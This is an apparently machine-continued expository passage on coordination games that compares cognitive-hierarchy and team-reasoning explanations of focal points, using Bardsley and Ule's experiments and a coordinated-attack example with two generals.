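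One explanation is a cognitive hierarchy that starts from whatever stands out. Level-0 players pick the option that catches their attention, and everyone else expects this and picks it too. Another explanation is team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the pair, and does her part. She doesn't first predict her partner's choice, so team reasoning has no order k.

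Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments to compare these explanations. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy. In one game that Bardsley and Ule (2017) describe in *Focal points revisited*, people had to match their partner's choice from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. They most often chose Ford, the only ordinary brand. People tended to choose differently when they only had to guess which option would stand out to others, which counts against the salience explanation.

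In another game, the options were three 10s and a 9, and players who chose the same option won the amount it showed. The most common choice was 9. If both players aim for a 10 but cannot tell the 10s apart, they match a third of the time and win 3.33 on average, whereas they are sure to win 9 if both choose the 9.

Cognitive hierarchy also did well in many of the games. Team reasoning cannot explain how people match on heads or tails, for example, because both ways of matching are equally good for the pair. To choose between them, people need something outside the payoffs, such as a habit of saying "heads" first. The evidence suggests that people use both methods, depending on the game.

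Bardsley and Ule also tested a different cognitive hierarchy, which starts from random choice. In many coordination games it makes the same predictions as team reasoning. If the options are 10, 9 and 8, for instance, 10 is both the best choice for the pair and the best response to a random partner. To tell the two theories apart, they used a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount. If they differ, both lose the larger number.

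The pair does best if both choose 10. Against a random partner, choosing 10 loses 8.0 points on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2. Deeper reasoning would not help, because the best response to someone who chooses 2 is also 2. Participants played once with a partner whose number a computer drew at random and once with a partner who chose freely. When the partner chose freely, the most common behaviour fitted team reasoning rather than a response to random play, although some choices fitted neither. A second experiment used harder games to make people doubt their partners' ability, but even then only a few behaved as if their partner were choosing at random.

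Team reasoning would also help the two generals. Their best joint plan is for each to attack as soon as they know the enemy is weak. With ε = 0.01, this plan earns each general an average of 0.98 points when the enemy is weak. Perfectly rational generals abandon it because, if Ann's first message goes unanswered, she thinks Ben probably hasn't received it and that she would lose half a point on average by attacking.

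If the generals shared their points, as Mu and colleagues' agents share their rewards, Ben's partner would have a reason to follow the plan. After one unanswered message, the pair would lose 0.01 points on average if she attacked, but almost a point if she held back, because Ben would attack alone whenever her message had arrived. The induction would then fail at its third step, even for generals with no limit on their reasoning.

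In the A/B game, "What should we do?" has two equally good answers, so Ann and Ben would still need a way to choose between them, such as a shared habit of giving the first option to the person whose name comes first alphabetically.
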